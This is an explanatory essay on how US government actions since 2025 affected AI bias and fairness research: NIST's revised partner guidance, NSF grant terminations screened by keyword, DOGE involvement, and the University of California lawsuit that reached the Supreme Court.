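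Since 2025 the charge that bias research is political has affected US government rules. NIST, the institute that tests face recognition software, also worked with outside scientists through the US AI Safety Institute. Smith describes new guidance, reported by Wired, in which NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of these partners. The previous agreement had encouraged them to look for bias and discrimination in what models produce, but the new one told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

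Smith points to similar language in an executive order President Trump issued in January 2025, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". She argues that calling fairness research ideological is itself political.

Still, political bias in a language model is reasonable to study. Suppose a chatbot agrees to write 95 of 100 speeches for one party but only 70 of 100 matching speeches for the other. Researchers would measure this difference between groups of users in much the same way as Buolamwini and Gebru measured errors in facial analysis software. The guidance is therefore hard to defend as a move away from studying bias. It favoured work on one form of bias and removed the general term for such research.

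It also removed "AI safety", which doesn't fit the idea that governments drop bias to concentrate on loss of control.

The practical effect is uncertain. Guidance on skills does not forbid testing a model for racial bias, and NIST has continued its own demographic tests of face recognition software. Smith's April 2025 article includes no count of projects that partners changed or abandoned.

### Grants ended by keyword

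Government grant decisions had more definite effects. Under executive orders that Trump issued in January 2025, agencies had to stop funding projects linked to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or to other subjects his administration opposed. By 21 May, NSF had ended 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*.

The Hechinger Report found that many of these grants were in a database of about 3,400 that Senator Ted Cruz had compiled. Cruz said that the projects in it promoted DEI or "neo-Marxist class warfare propaganda", an extreme form of the charge that the research is political. One researcher told The Hechinger Report that NSF's notice ruled out an appeal, although researchers can ordinarily appeal decisions they think are unfair or mistaken.

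In June 2025, six University of California researchers led by Neeta Thakur, a physician, sued the agencies on behalf of others at the university. In July 2026, the agencies admitted that they had used keywords to screen for grants that conflicted with the administration's priorities, according to the Associated Press' *White House admits it used keywords related to diversity, gender and COVID-19* (2026). The admission came in signed stipulations, which are facts that both sides in a lawsuit accept. The researchers' lawyers wrote that the agencies had not ended any of the grants over a breach of its terms.

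Higher Ed Dive describes how NSF did it:

1. It took a list of search terms from a report. They included "equitable", "hate speech", "historically", "inclusivity" and "women and gender".
2. It used the list and an internal search tool to pick out grants by "general criteria", without assessing each one.
3. It told the recipients by form letter that their funding was ending.

NSF told the court that it had not considered what each researcher would lose and had not moved the money to other projects. It listed the University of California grants it had ended this way but did not say which term had triggered each decision.

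A word search is a bad way to find political research because the same words have nonpolitical uses. A Senate committee that went through NSF's grants treated "biased" as a suspect word, according to *In War Against DEI in Science, Researchers See Collateral Damage*, but a statistician might use it to describe an estimate that needs correcting. Similarly, a geologist might write that a river has "historically" flooded in spring.

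The largest grant on the committee's list gave more than $29 million to a supercomputing centre in Illinois that provides computing power for AI research. The centre's director, William Gropp, did not know exactly why the grant was listed, but suggested it might be because the project aimed to help minority-serving institutions and states that had received less research money, many of them Republican-leaning. The committee said it had individually reviewed every grant above $1 million, which would include this one.

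### Who chose among the flagged grants

Campus Reform's *NSF cancels $1.1B in grants, most tied to DEI programs* reports an analysis by the Urban Institute, a research organisation. NSF had cancelled 4% of its active projects. Nearly 90% of the cancelled grants contained words such as "diverse", "underrepresented" or "equitable", compared with about 50% of the others. Since many grants containing these words were kept, the words alone probably didn't decide which grants ended.

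That means NSF cancelled 40 of every 1,000 active grants, and 36 of those 40 contained such a word. Of the 960 that survived, 480 also contained one. So NSF cancelled about 7% of the grants with such a word (36 of 516), roughly eight times the rate for grants without one (under 1%, or 4 of 484). The other 93% of grants with such a word may have survived because NSF used a narrower list than the Urban Institute did, or because someone was choosing among the flagged grants.

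There is evidence that people did intervene in grant terminations. *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (Alder, 2026) describes messages involving Zachary Terrell, who worked with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting initiative. In spring 2025, Terrell recommended ending grants from programmes that Congress had required, and he used a list from the Florida governor's office. On 19 May he wrote that the White House had just sent him "a list of misinformation related grants that should be terminated".

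Michael Kratsios, Trump's top science adviser, had told Congress in July 2026 that the White House was not involved in which proposals NSF funds. Asked about the messages, the White House said he had been speaking for his own office. It defended DOGE's work as guidance to agencies on following the executive order. The records came from Democracy Forward, which often sues the administration, but Terrell's message is direct evidence regardless of who released it.

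This is the best-documented link between what people in power thought of a subject and what happened to research on it. But the messages concern misinformation and the list is redacted, so they don't show that the White House singled out research on AI bias.

### The government's reasons and the courts' response

The administration argues that it need not keep funding research that no longer fits its priorities, as Whitehurst (2026) reports in *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration appeal over DEI funding cuts*. The Justice Department has also told the court that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, does not apply to competitive grants, according to Law360's *DOJ Seeks To Beat UC Researchers' Challenge Of Grant Axings*. In a separate case about health research, the department said that courts should not second-guess funding decisions and that DEI policies can "conceal insidious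 racial discrimination", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

The argument about priorities has some merit. Every government decides which research to pay for, and NSF's fairness programme came from such a decision. But cancelling a project that is already funded is more disruptive than choosing different projects next year, since it can leave students without pay and data half collected. A government's lack of interest in a subject is also not evidence that the findings are wrong.

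Whether the argument about discrimination applies depends on what a grant was for. It could apply to a training scheme that admits people by race. It does not fit a study that counts a computer program's errors in each racial group, because the counting doesn't give anyone a place or take one away. An agency would have to read the proposal to tell the two apart, and the keyword method avoided that step. By the test used for critics of individual papers, the method amounts to dismissal, because nobody had to dispute anything in the research.

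In June 2025, Judge Rita Lin ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore the University of California grants. Bloomberg Government's *Anti-DEI UC Research Grant Cuts Are Likely Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the appeals court agreed on 26 May 2026 that the terminations were probably unconstitutional, because the government had aimed them at viewpoints it disliked. The court reversed the part of her order on terminations by form letter, holding that the administrative law claims belonged in a different court.

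On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, and no justice publicly dissented, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). This leaves the appeals court's preliminary ruling in place but does not mean the justices agreed with it. The researchers have asked Lin to declare the terminations unconstitutional without a trial, but as of 22 November she had not given a final judgment. She also still had to rule on 283 Energy Department grants, which the researchers say the government ended because they were in states that voted for Kamala Harris in 2024.

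CalMatters' *Supreme Court rejects Trump’s bid to cancel UC research grants over DEI* (2026) puts the University of California's losses at more than $900 million between January and July 2025, and reports that agencies have restored almost all of the grants. The UC case covers only part of the national cuts. In August 2025, the Supreme Court allowed the administration to cancel hundreds of health research grants while a lawsuit over them continued.

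### How much of this was AI research

No published count appears to exist of how many of the 1,752 NSF grants concerned AI, let alone AI bias. An early group of about 430 included work on AI and on detecting deepfakes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* mentions a computer scientist studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant for teaching people about AI, which she had thought was "totally safe", as Miller and Zimmer report in *National Science Foundation terminates hundreds of active research awards*. She received no official explanation.

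These examples don't show that AI bias was a main target. NSF's education directorate accounted for 839 of the terminations and $888 million of the funding, so many of the grants were probably for teaching or recruiting students rather than testing software. NSF has published the full list, and a researcher could count the grants on AI bias by reading the abstracts. Searching for the word "bias" would not be enough, for the same reason that it was a poor way to choose which grants to terminate.

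The number of new grants has also fallen. At one point in the 2026 fiscal year, NSF's computing directorate, which funds AI research, had made 474 awards, 43% fewer than the average of 838 by the same point in 2021 to 2024, according to the AAU, an association of research universities. The drop affects researchers who design chips as well as those who study discrimination, so a bias researcher who failed to get a grant in 2026 can't assume that the subject was the reason.

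The Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001* reports that 34% of NSF's awards contained DEI terms in 2022 and 9% did in 2025. The article presents this as a success for Trump's campaign against "woke" research, but the drop may partly reflect applicants avoiding those terms. If 34 of every 100 funded proposals used to contain DEI terms, the share would fall to 9% whether 25 of those researchers deleted the terms and did the same work, or NSF turned down their projects and funded 25 others without such terms. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing what the projects set out to study.
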